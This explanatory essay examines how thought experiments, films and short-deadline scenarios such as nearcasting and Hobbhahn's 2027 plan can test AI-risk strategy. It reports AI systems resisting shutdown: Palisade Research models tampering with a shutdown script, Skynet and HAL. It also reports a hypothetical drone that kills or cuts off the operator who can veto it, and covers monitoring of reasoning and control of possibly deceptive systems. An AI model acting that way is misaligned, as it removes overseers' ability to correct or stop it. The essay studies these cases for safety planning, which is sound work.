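# Fiction and thought experiments as tests of AI risk strategy under extreme time pressure

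## What does it mean to steelman an AI-risk thought experiment?

People who worry about catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence often have to reason from imagined cases, because the events they fear have not happened. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses "catastrophic risk" loosely to mean the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. In some of the best-known imagined cases, transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world on the scale of an industrial revolution or more, is months away and dangerous in some way, and the people who could act have few actions left. Writers have presented such cases as stories, games, planning assumptions and forecasts, and they disagree about how much anyone can learn from them about what to do now.

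A thought experiment is an imagined case with stated premises, used to find out what follows from them. A premise is anything the author takes as given, including the deadline and the actions the author rules out. A scenario is a step-by-step account of one possible course of events, which its author may or may not offer as a forecast. To steelman an argument or a scenario is to build its strongest version before judging it, whether or not one accepts it.

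Here is a specimen to work on. It is an invention, and a deliberately bad one.

> The head of a large AI developer, a vain man who wants to run the world, learns one Monday that in 26 weeks his company will have AI that can automate its own research. A spy reports that a rival is eight weeks behind. A bribery scandal has paralysed the legislature, so no new law can pass in time. The company's safety team begs him to stop, and he laughs.

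The thought experiment raises a real problem about time, but its cartoonish story makes that problem hard to see. Anyone who dislikes where the argument is heading can dismiss it by pointing to the spy in the story.

### Charity, imitation and belief

The word "steelman" began as the opposite of "straw man", a weak version of an opponent's argument that a debater sets up to knock down. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger (2022) defines steelmanning as addressing the best form of someone's argument, even if that person presented a different one.

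The principle of charity is a rule for interpreting people. It tells a reader to take a speaker's words in the most rational sense they will bear. A charitable reader of the specimen would ask whether "automate its own research" covers choosing the questions and running the experiments, or only writing the code, and would settle on the sense that fits the rest of the story. She would leave the spy in, since the author plainly meant there to be a spy. A steelmanner takes the spy out. (In practice people use "charity" for both activities and for good manners as well, which is why Bensinger wants to drop the word.)

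The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in a 2011 Econlib post. Named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for human in conversation, it tests whether someone can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested that he join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. To pass as the specimen's author, a sceptic about fast AI progress would have to give the author's actual reasons, including the ones the sceptic thinks are poor.

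Steelmanning a scenario does not require believing it. A post on Econlib (2014) answers people who object that thought experiments describe situations that aren't real. It gives a valid form of argument: if A were true, then if B were true, C would be true; but if B were true, C would be false; therefore A is false. Moral philosophers use this form to reject theories. To apply it to a strategy, let A be the claim that an emergency plan is good enough for every AI crisis, B the 26-week crisis, and C a safe outcome. If the plan would fail in the 26-week crisis, it is not good enough for every crisis, even if that crisis never happens.

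The "if" has to mean the everyday "if it were so". In formal logic, the material conditional counts every if-statement with a false first half as true. On that reading, a crisis that never happens would make both statements about it true, and nothing would follow about the plan. The argument also requires knowing what would really happen in the crisis, which is what people mostly disagree about. And it doesn't count against a plan meant only for slower crises.

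### The dispute over steelmanning

Bensinger thinks steelmanning is a useful niche skill but a bad habit in ordinary argument. He says that what a person believes is a question of fact, and that replacing the belief with a better one makes it harder to notice the mistake and to understand what the person does next. He quotes two people whose arguments others have steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, who has funded a good deal of work on AI risk, wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks the supposed improvement is usually weaker than the original.

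This can easily happen with AI risk. Bensinger adds in the LessWrong comments on his post that the habit does the most damage to views that rest on novel and foreign background assumptions. Suppose the specimen is based on the assumption that progress will leap once AI automates research. A reader who finds the leap absurd will be tempted to "improve" it into a gentle climb over ten years. The new version is easier to believe but no longer contains a crisis.

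The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey (2014), in *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, call an argument that someone else has strengthened an "iron man", and they think that building one is sometimes a fallacy. One of their cases is a television interview in which the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. He had, and the interviewer was right. A blogger then defended Cantor with a much better claim, that tax rates fell over Reagan's presidency as a whole, and used it to accuse the interviewer of dishonesty. Aikin and Casey list four conditions, any of which makes the repair a mistake:

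- the argument is clearly unlikely to be relevant or successful even after the repair;
- the repair will take more time than there is, while clearer issues wait;
- answering this speaker will encourage more badly formed arguments;
- the repair makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

The last condition matters a lot for published scenarios. An author repeats the blogger's trick by quietly fixing a scenario after the reviews come in and then complaining that the reviewers misrepresented it.

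By contrast, Zack M. Davis (2024) defends steelmanning in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, because he usually wants to learn about the world and only occasionally about what someone else believes. If a small repair would turn a flawed criticism of his ideas into a damaging one, he learns something by making the repair but nothing by rebutting the original. He compares this to programmers, who routinely accept a colleague's suggested change with corrections of their own without anyone feeling misrepresented. He concedes that some people make an argument worse when they think they are improving it, and that they should have to pass the Ideological Turing Test first. A commenter on the post suggests that steelmanning is best for positions rather than people, which seems about right.

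For testing a strategy, Davis has the better case. A ministry that wants to know whether its emergency plan would work on 26 weeks' warning learns very little from seeing the plan succeed in a cartoon version of the crisis, because a real crisis would not share the flaws of the first description. Bensinger's objection still applies to the labelling, so whoever repairs a scenario should put their own name on the repaired version and keep the original next to it. It also helps to ask the original author whether the repairs removed something that mattered.

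### Repairing the specimen

Without its decoration the specimen has three stated premises.

1. In 26 weeks the developer will have AI that can automate its own research.
2. A rival will reach the same point eight weeks later, in week 34.
3. No new law can pass in time.

The steelmanned version also needs some premises that the draft left out. Automated research has to be dangerous, presumably because the systems would then improve faster than anyone could check them. The people in the story have to know the dates, or at least believe them. The rival has to keep going whatever the developer does. Stating these premises lets a reader reject a specific one, which is more useful than rejecting the tone.

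The next step is to remove incidental details. A fair test is whether deleting a detail changes anybody's options. By this test, the Monday can be cut. The spy can too, since the developer could guess at the rival's progress from its published results, and so can the scandal, since a contested bill can easily take more than half a year in an honest legislature. Each extra detail is another thing that could be false. If a story contains five incidental details, each with an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about a third.

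Motives are details too, but they stay because they explain why nobody takes the obvious way out. The revised scenario has no villain but is still dangerous. The head of the developer now thinks that the rival is more careless and would take the lead if he stopped. The head of the rival thinks the same about the developer. The safety team has worrying test results that competent people interpret differently, and the legislators have heard warnings like this before.

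Removing unnecessary detail from the scenario lets the reader compare a safeguard's lead time, which runs from the decision to its effect, with the time available. A safeguard with a lead time of 30 weeks is four weeks late if everyone continues at full speed. It is ready just in time if the developer is willing to wait four weeks, giving up half of its eight-week advantage. A safeguard that takes 40 weeks is too late even if the developer gives up its whole advantage, unless the rival slows down as well.

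The strongest version of a scenario is the one that is hardest to dismiss, and repairs that add more doom or close more exits can easily make it weaker. LessWrong's *Least convenient possible world* (2009) has a rule for people who dispute a general argument: assume that every specific detail favours the argument. If someone objects that the two company heads could simply telephone each other, the steelmanner can plausibly reply that they did, and that neither could check the other's promise to stop. But premise 3 excludes only new laws, and a government might already have powers it could use. To rule that out too, the steelmanner would have to abolish the existing regulators, courts and emergency statutes, and no real country is like that. For worlds that are nearly impossible, the second half of the rule is to grant that the argument is valid there and dispute whether it applies to ours.

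### Four uses, four standards

Whether the repaired specimen is any good depends on what somebody wants it for.

Taken as a forecast, the specimen makes claims about the world that events can prove wrong. A scenario on its own only describes a course that events could take. It becomes a forecast when its author states how likely that course or some outcome is, which here means attaching odds to the 26 weeks and the eight. One result proves little, so the fair standard is a record over many such claims, in which things given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

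That standard is hard to meet for AI. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI strategy, points out that forecasters like to start from how often similar events have happened, and that there are no past transitions to transformative AI to count. It cites a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which predictions about AI progress narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. Metaculus did better in a separate analysis of other AI questions. Convergence Analysis also cites a tournament in which subject experts and proven forecasters debated AI extinction risk for months without converging. The specimen adds nothing to this record, because an invented crisis is not evidence that a real one is coming.

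A scenario tests plans well if it separates those that would work from those that would fail, for reasons that would carry over to a real crisis. The dates can be wrong and the test still sound, much as an engineer can test a bridge with more weight than any lorry will bring. Koessler and Schuett report little evidence that the scenarios organisations write in this way come true, and they warn against relying on them as predictions. They still recommend the technique to AI companies, partly to prepare for emergencies. Staff would list worst cases, such as a model that is leaked or escapes onto the internet, work out what harm each could lead to, and write response plans. Two more specialised ways to test strategy are nearcasting, which assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's, and scenario scrutiny, which requires a plausible story in which a policy helps.

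A single scenario tests a strategy only weakly, however. Convergence Analysis recommends comparing strategies across several futures, which planners build by varying features such as the timeline (the time until AI reaches a stated level) and the difficulty of making AI safe. Three values for each of these two features give nine scenarios. The features also interact. For example, someone who would normally prefer AI to arrive later might prefer it sooner if safety turned out to be easy. If the specimen's three stated and three unstated premises could each take three values, it would be one scenario out of 729. Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, listed 14 features and arrived at 15,116,544 combinations, which they reduced to four scenarios with an expert survey and a computer. Most strategies will do well in some futures and badly in others, so planners still have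 to forecast which futures are likelier, but testing gives them a better idea of what to forecast.

A scenario can also reveal neglected options. Premise 3 gives a careful reader reason to look for powers that governments already hold, and premise 2 raises the question of how two firms could verify each other's pauses. The scenario succeeds in this use if it leads to an action that nobody had considered and that still seems worth taking when the reader sets the scenario aside. Plausibility matters least for this use, because a far-fetched story can prompt a sensible idea. Even Bensinger recommends steelmen for thinking "outside the box".

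Finally, a scenario can train people to make decisions, in which case the evidence that it works is how they perform afterward. *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning, and cope* describes a workshop exercise built on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn the game's rules by moving objects around. In the exercise, they must instead write out a complete plan for a level, give each step a probability, make two or three guesses about any mechanic they haven't met, and aim to solve the level on the first try. A trainer could check whether a group's later plans work more often, and whether the steps the group rates as likely to succeed usually do. The puzzle can give people practice in planning even though it doesn't resemble an AI crisis.

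### Whose clock is running?

"Extreme time pressure" can describe the people in the scenario or the person thinking about it. A chess problem may require mate in three moves, but the solver can take a week to find it. In blitz chess, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Like the three moves, the 26 weeks in the specimen limit what the developer, the rival and the government can get done, but a reader can spend a year on the case, consult a lawyer about existing powers and look up the lead time of every safeguard. The *Baba Is You* exercise limits the number of attempts, not the time.

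Studying a scenario without time pressure can show whether any action is fast enough, but not whether tired officials with other duties would find that action and agree on it. Testing that requires putting people under a running clock. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude from a group's failure against the clock that there was nothing it could have done. A tabletop exercise, in which people take roles and respond to an unfolding scenario, makes this mistake easy. If the organisers fit the specimen's 26 weeks into a four-hour afternoon, the players get about nine minutes for each week of the story, so a bad decision may be due more to the exercise's compressed schedule than to the scenario's 26-week limit.

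## What can a fictional AI disaster show?

Most people first encounter the idea of an AI catastrophe in a film, and they rarely see one with its premises laid out as they are in the 26-week example. Films are also easier to remember than lists of premises, so people keep citing them in arguments about real AI. People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to welcome these films.

### The case against fictional evidence

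In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the classic complaint about reasoning from fiction. When he tried to explain advanced AI, more than half of his listeners brought up *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. None of them believed the stories were true, but he objected to starting from them at all.

A novelist has to commit to specific details, whereas a forecaster can spread her belief over many outcomes or admit that she doesn't know. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a man creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody would read a whole novel like that, so a story follows one sequence of events, and a title like *The Matrix* makes dozens of separate guesses look like one package.

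Authors also choose details because they make a good plot. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an ending may be much more likely than heroes beating an army of robots, but it would be less entertaining.

The audience then starts from the author's choices. Yudkowsky explains the harm in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely futures and *The Matrix* is one of them. It takes 98 bits of evidence to narrow them to four, and only two more to pick one. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped the first 98 bits. Even if the answer is no, the discussion has started from the film's human prisoners and robot armies.

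Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day the machines turn on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Yet people will answer a remark about very smart AI by asking whether it didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on some other planet. Yudkowsky once did this himself. Someone had cited a feeble character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't add much to intelligence, and Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he remembered that the character didn't exist. (Psychologists have run experiments on whether imagining an event makes it seem likelier, which is a different matter from whether it should.)

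He is right that a story can't count as data. Vinge could have written the character as brilliant without changing how useful brain-computer interfaces really are. His objection is much weaker against someone who takes an argument from a story and then defends it without relying on the story. The objection also applies well beyond films. The 26 weeks in the specimen are as invented as anything in Vinge, and even *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published with its reasoning, follows a single line of events until it splits into two endings.

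### Is AI risk like *Terminator*?

In the *Terminator* films, the US military hands its defences to a computer network called Skynet. Skynet starts a nuclear war, hunts the survivors with humanoid robots, and sends one of the robots back in time to kill the mother of the future resistance leader. In a 2021 podcast the journalist Kelsey Piper said that AI risk doesn't look much like this, and that films about robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the problem. The pseudonymous blogger skluug replied with an essay called "AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not".

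The essay reduces the worry to two premises, that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. These premises make for a plausible film and, according to skluug, are also why real AI might cause a catastrophe.

In the scripts that skluug quotes, Skynet acts in self-defense, not out of the loathing that Piper objected to. A character in the first film explains that Skynet came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. This is close to what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, similarly attacks the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it expects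 to endanger the mission.

Other objections are stronger. The essay concedes that time travel is unrealistic and that the machines never do anything very clever. Readers added that the films put the danger in metal soldiers instead of in intelligence, and spend hours on gunfights that humans can win. Some also warned that busy engineers and officials dismiss anything that sounds like a film. The essay's author later admitted that calling the usual denials dishonest had been too idealistic, and that the comparison fits only extinction by AI with the wrong goals and not, for example, mass surveillance. One reader who often explains AI risk to newcomers said the newcomers had no trouble ignoring the robots and the time travel, and that the film made the danger feel more real. That is one person's impression, and nobody in the exchange had tested it.

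Most of this is a dispute about publicity. A strategist needs something stronger than skluug's premises, because both contain the word "may" and so they show only that a disaster is possible. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, discuss the case with no film in it. Their two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and they sort the ways this could happen into four kinds of story:

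- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful;
- people ban the research;
- the powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

*Terminator*'s scriptwriters ruled out all four of these ways to escape and didn't have to justify it, but anyone who uses the film as a warning has to explain why each one would fail.

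### What is left without the plot

The second film has the more detailed chronology. After Congress passes a funding bill, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from humans. It learns at a "geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. When the operators try to shut it down, it attacks. They have had 25 days, compared with 26 weeks in the specimen.

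The test from the specimen, whether removing a detail changes anybody's options, also applies here. The humanoid robots can be removed because the missiles have already caused most of the deaths. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, also describes such robots as unlikely. The exact minute on the clock can be removed too. Self-awareness matters only if it changes what Skynet can do, and a chess program will defend its queen without being aware of anything.

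Time travel changes people's options by giving the humans a second try. The long and fairly even war also changes their options, and skluug notes that there would be no film without it. If the story had neither, the humans would be worse off. The needs of the plot have made this disaster milder in some respects, so a realistic version of a film can be more frightening than the film itself.

Two causal claims remain.

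One claim is that an AI system may resist being shut down. It could do so without hatred or fear, if it pursues a goal, can predict that being switched off would stop it from reaching that goal, and has some way to interfere. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Some models tampered with the shutdown script and carried on. Training that rewards finished tasks may be enough to explain this, and solving maths problems is very different from controlling missiles. Still, the result gives the claim some support beyond reasoning alone.

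The other claim is that competition pushes people to hand over control before they are ready. AISafety.info lists this among the things that people defend in the films. Reynolds (2023) collected real remarks by American defence officials in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, talked in 2016 about a "Terminator conundrum". These remarks show that senior officials felt the pressure, but they do not independently confirm the film, because the officials were thinking in its terms. Reynolds worries that this language encourages a race and hides duller military uses of AI, such as sorting data and helping to choose targets.

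Without its plot, the film is a conditional argument. If fear of a rival leads a government to give a goal-directed system control of something dangerous, and if the system can foresee and obstruct a shutdown, then a shutdown attempted in a panic may come too late and may even set off the attack. Anyone writing a shutdown plan therefore has reason to test the switch before handing over control and to keep it out of the system's reach. The argument does not support the 25 days, or the idea that there would be only one system to worry about.

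### Two philosophers' tests

John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that thought experiments are arguments. They assume a hypothetical situation and add details that the general conclusion doesn't need. On this view, a thought experiment is exactly as good as the argument it contains, so we can check a frightening story by writing out its argument and seeing whether it is still persuasive. The shutdown claim remains reasonably persuasive, but "AI will wage a long war against us with metal skeletons" doesn't, because only the story's imagery supports it.

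Rachel Cooper defends a rival account in *Thought Experiments*. She thinks the experimenter takes a "what if" question and adjusts her picture of the world to fit it. The scenario is possible if she ends up with a consistent model, and impossible if she can't build one. This is closer to what a good novelist does, and it explains why writing a story can turn up problems that are easy to miss in a list of premises. A writer who has to get Skynet from a funding bill to a war must decide who could have stopped it in between. But consistency does little to show that a scenario will happen, because a great many incompatible futures are consistent and almost all of them won't happen.

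James Wilson, who has written about thought experiments in ethics, borrows a distinction from the design of real experiments. A thought experiment has internal validity if it supports a sound conclusion about the imagined case, and external validity if that conclusion carries over to real cases. People who argue about films tend to confuse the two. One can soundly conclude that Skynet's operators should have worked out how to shut it down before it became self-aware. To apply that conclusion to a real company, one has to show that the company's position is similar in the ways that matter. That depends on whether its system controls anything that could do great harm, whether there would be earlier, smaller signs of trouble, and whether staff could try again if the first shutdown failed. If a company could shut down a misbehaving system and then study what went wrong, the film's lesson mostly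 doesn't apply to it.

A fictional disaster is useful to a strategist when its argument can be stated without the story's imagery and the causes in that argument also operate in the real world. The first condition is much easier to meet because an author can arrange the events of a story however they like.

### Sixty hours to save Harry Potter

Yudkowsky, the critic of fictional evidence, also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction in which Harry has a scientific education. At the end of chapter 113, he set his readers what he called their final exam. Harry stands naked, holding only his wand, facing the villain Voldemort and 36 armed followers. Readers had 60 hours, until just after midnight Pacific time on 3 March 2015, to find a way for him to avoid immediate death. If they failed, they would get "a shorter and sadder ending".

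The rules excluded easy solutions. No help was coming, and nothing could persuade Voldemort to be good. Harry could use only powers that the story had already shown. Voldemort's followers would fire if Harry raised his wand or spoke in anything except the language of snakes, in which it is impossible to lie. Yudkowsky also refused to accept vague answers, so a reader who wanted Harry to talk his way out had to work out what Harry would say. That is an excellent rule, and many real emergency plans would break it. For example, "the company will coordinate with government" leaves out what the company would actually do.

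In the published solution, Harry silently turns a little of his wand into threads of carbon, loops them round his enemies and pulls them tight. One reader recalled that many people had suggested something similar within minutes. In the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, March 2015* (2015), a reader complained that the story had never settled whether a wand can change itself, comparing it to a gun, which can't shoot itself. Another agreed that it was unfair to ask readers to guess at magic they didn't fully understand. Several pointed out that Voldemort had been very careful until then, yet left his prisoner armed. Yudkowsky considered rewriting the chapter to make the mistake more believable, with Harry paralysed and most of Voldemort's followers watching for outside interference.

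A real crisis can't be revised after the answers come in, and it comes with no promise that a way out exists. Knowing that there is one makes any puzzle easier. The author's habits also give readers clues. After an earlier and gentler puzzle, HPMOR's *Author’s Notes, Ch. 81* told readers that "Your job is to outwit the universe, not the author". But the same note suggests that they could have found a missing piece by remembering that a detail in a story usually appears for a reason, which is a way of outwitting the author. An engineer in a real emergency can't rely on that convention, because many of the details are there for no reason.

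The exercise can still test how people search for solutions. In the earlier puzzle, the readers together found almost every part of the intended answer, and Yudkowsky noticed where individuals went wrong. Many overlooked simple solutions in favor of complicated ones, or mistook honest clues for tricks. Those habits could also do harm in a real emergency, so a trainer might reasonably use a puzzle like this to look for them. The result would reveal little about how Harry would cope, because he had about a minute, while the readers had 60 hours and could help one another. It also couldn't show whether people in a real crisis would have any tool comparable to Harry's wand.

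### A drone that killed nobody

The readers of chapter 113 at least knew that they were reading fiction. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air and space combat in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) reported his talk for the Society. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* noted that the passage about him had the heading "Is Skynet here already?"

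The report described a drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving the final yes or no. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so it attacked the operator when he got in the way by saying no. After its trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, it destroyed the communication tower he used to send orders. The report introduced this account with the words "one simulated test saw", which the programmer Simon Willison copied onto his blog on 1 June and later had to correct (Willison, 2023).

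The story spread quickly, and according to Aviacionline, both the specialist and the mass media took it as a kind of confirmation of *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Then the US Air Force denied that the test had ever happened. The next day, the Society said that Hamilton had retracted his remarks, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. The correction stated that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* carried the correction at the top of the page, but the page's address still contains the original false headline.

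Hamilton added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He was partly right, because the story is quite good as an argument of Norton's kind. If a system gets points for destroying targets, a veto reduces its score, and penalizing one way of removing the veto leaves the other ways open. This holds whether or not anyone builds the drone, and a programmer who patches one loophole at a time should take it seriously.

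A simulation would have provided evidence, which the argument alone can't, that a system trained in this way really finds the strategy. It might not, because the drone would need to have learned that the operator exists, that his orders travel through the tower, and that destroying the tower would stop him from vetoing a strike. A designer might also have given it no points for an unauthorised strike, in which case killing the operator wouldn't raise its score. For about a day, many readers believed that somebody had checked these things. They should have become more worried when they heard the report, then returned to their earlier view of the argument when it was corrected.

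### Catastrophe stories in policy

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think something similar happens on a much larger scale. In the journal *AI and Ethics*, they use the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" to describe speculation that drops the "if" and keeps only the "then". They argue that stories of catastrophic AI already shape policy. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety issued a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament.

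They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI to find out what such futures take for granted. Many of the papers gave numbers for the date or probability of disaster, which the reviewers think makes speculation seem precise. Some described a sudden leap to uncontrollable AI. The reviewers think these descriptions imply that humanity has only a short time to act, but leave it unclear what signs readers should watch for. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) makes the related argument that deterministic stories about AI draw attention away from measures governments could take today.

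None of this shows that the catastrophes won't happen, since a claim can be dramatic and convenient for powerful companies and still be true. Every scenario under extreme time pressure assumes a short window, and noticing how that assumption affects the audience doesn't settle whether it is correct. The sample is also limited. The reviewers searched two academic databases in September 2024 and acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so they would have missed many of the more detailed scenarios.

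Their most useful finding is that almost none of the papers mentioned the conditions AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and the political climate. Most presented AI as something that grows more capable by itself. Bareis and colleagues treat this as a reason to turn attention from the worst possible outcome to how people build and use AI now, but the finding is also useful to anyone repairing a scenario. The specimen has a developer, a rival, a safety team and a legislature, but no suppliers of chips or electricity. If they were added, the 26 weeks may turn out to depend on a delivery that somebody could delay.

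## How do researchers plan from a short deadline?

Whether anyone could delay that delivery depends on who makes the chips, who has ordered them and which officials have the power to hold a shipment. A reader could look most of this up for a crisis set next year, but not for one set in 2050, when the companies and the officials' powers may be quite different. Partly for this reason, some researchers plan for AI that arrives soon, whether or not they expect it to.

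### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, who had grants to give out, had found that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. For example, helping the most careful AI company move faster looks like a mistake if the main danger is haste, but sensible if the main danger is that someone careless will build powerful AI first. To choose, a donor would need to know how likely powerful AI is to end up with harmful goals of its own, which is hard to estimate for a technology that nobody has designed yet and that may be decades away.

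In 2022 Karnofsky proposed nearcasting, which means answering the big strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from "nowcasting", as in FiveThirtyEight's Now-Cast, which estimated who would win an election held that day. That is easier to work out than who will win the real one. Karnofsky thought imagining transformative AI today was going a bit far, so he set his own nearcast slightly in the future.

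Fixing the date supplies facts. "How can people make sure that an AI system is safe?" has no definite answer, because it depends on how the system works, who is building it and how much of a hurry they are in. Karnofsky asked instead about an imaginary company called Magma, a name he took from an earlier analysis by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. His main premises were these:

- Magma's leaders have good reason to think that they can build AI able to automate scientific research soon, say within a year.
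- They train it by trial and error on many kinds of task, with people rewarding the behaviour they approve of.
- Nobody can tell much about what is going on inside it.
- Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer, without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe one in the meantime.
- The rest of the world has changed fairly little.

Researchers can now ask much narrower questions, such as how a system rewarded for human approval might learn to win it without deserving it, and which checks would fit into the six months or more that Magma has to spare. Karnofsky's follow-up, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, lists tools that could help Magma. They include reading an AI system's internal state, which researchers could barely do at the time, and training deliberately limited systems, such as ones that don't plan many steps ahead.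 Other researchers can dispute an item on that list more easily than they can dispute the advice to "make AI safe".

The generous delay matters most to the result because it rules out the argument that a pause by Magma would only hand the job to someone worse. Magma has ample time for a four-month check, but the same check would take about twice as long as the eight-week lead held by the developer in the specimen.

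Karnofsky admitted that his premises fit together awkwardly. If the world has hardly changed and AI that can automate science is a year away, then an enormous change is about to happen more suddenly than he really expected. He kept the premises because a few momentous decisions are easier to think about than the twentieth time in a year that a company releases a slightly more dangerous model. He also thought that people would have the least time to react if such AI arrived early, so thinking done in advance would matter more. This is an argument about leverage, meaning the expected effect of work if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one.

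Unlike a forecast, a nearcast attaches no odds to the date. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some ways later. He advised trusting its broad themes over its details, much as one can predict that the world will warm over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month. He also hoped that people would repeat the exercise every so often and learn from how the answers changed.

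### A plan for 2027

Marius Hobbhahn wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) while working at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. He imagined the leaders of an AI company telling him that they fully believed they would build AGI by 2027, and that they would carry out his plan as long as it delayed them by no more than three months. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Hobbhahn's marker for it was an AI that could replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of ability. He thought 2027 was a likely date for this, but argued that even people who expected it later should give that date more than a 10% chance, and that this was reason enough to have a plan.

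His premises are deliberately gloomy. He assumes that safety researchers make no major breakthrough and have only improved versions of the tools they already use, that AI developers keep the same basic design, and that nobody is willing to stop racing. Governments may turn some voluntary commitments into rules, but they sign no major treaty, and the United States and Britain pass no large new law.

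With so little to work with, Hobbhahn cut his aims to two. The first is to keep the company's most capable model secure, so that nobody can steal it and it can't copy itself outside the company. The second is to make sure that the first AI to speed up safety research substantially isn't secretly working against its users, or at least can't succeed if it is. That AI could then do the research there had been no time for, perhaps a century's worth in less than a year. Hobbhahn compares the plan to giving a car brakes but not yet seat belts or airbags.

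A short deadline changes which work is worth doing. Hobbhahn puts monitoring, testing, security and restrictions on what an untrusted system can do in the first layer of his plan, because companies can build them from existing tools. He puts fundamental research in the second layer, because waiting for it to succeed would be too risky. He wonders whether some researchers should stop running experiments and instead write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out later. He would like everyone at an AI company to put safety first, as he imagines only a military organisation might, but he thinks there is probably no time to create such a culture. His plan would therefore need to work without relying on the judgement of staff, which probably means tight restrictions on most of them.

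The biggest technical change since 2022 is in how people would monitor the system. By 2025, some AI models wrote out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answered. Hobbhahn made close monitoring of that reasoning his main defence, provided that it stays readable and reflects the real reasons for what the model does. Reading a model's internal state is harder, and he didn't want to rely on researchers learning to do it in time. This is roughly the kind of lesson Karnofsky hoped to get from repeated nearcasts, although Hobbhahn attributes the readable reasoning to luck.

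Hobbhahn found a flaw in his own premises. His plan calls for a company to pay extra for a model whose reasoning people can read, but a company that refuses to wait more than three months might refuse that too. Anyone who writes a character who won't make one sacrifice should check whether that character accepts another too readily.

One reader objected that calling several measures essential implied that a company that skipped any of them would very probably cause a catastrophe. Hobbhahn agreed, and said he had meant only that skipping them would leave more risk than humanity should accept. This much weaker claim changes the advice for a company with time for only half of the measures. It should do as many as it can, whereas under the stronger claim it would have little reason to do any.

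Another reader asked how safety research at one company would stop a different company from building something unsafe. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out. If that gap is typical, a company that uses its full three months, about 13 weeks, will see a competitor catch up a month before it has finished. Hobbhahn's two aims would protect the leader's model from theft, but they wouldn't stop a competitor from building an equivalent itself.

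Later that month Josh Clymer, who had commented on Hobbhahn's draft, published a plan for an imagined company, also called Magma. Planning for one company is attractive because its managers can decide how to spend their own money and whom to let into the building. But they can't pass laws, so in such a plan government is something the company may lobby, help or wait for, and the writer can easily leave it in the background.

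### Where did the governments go?

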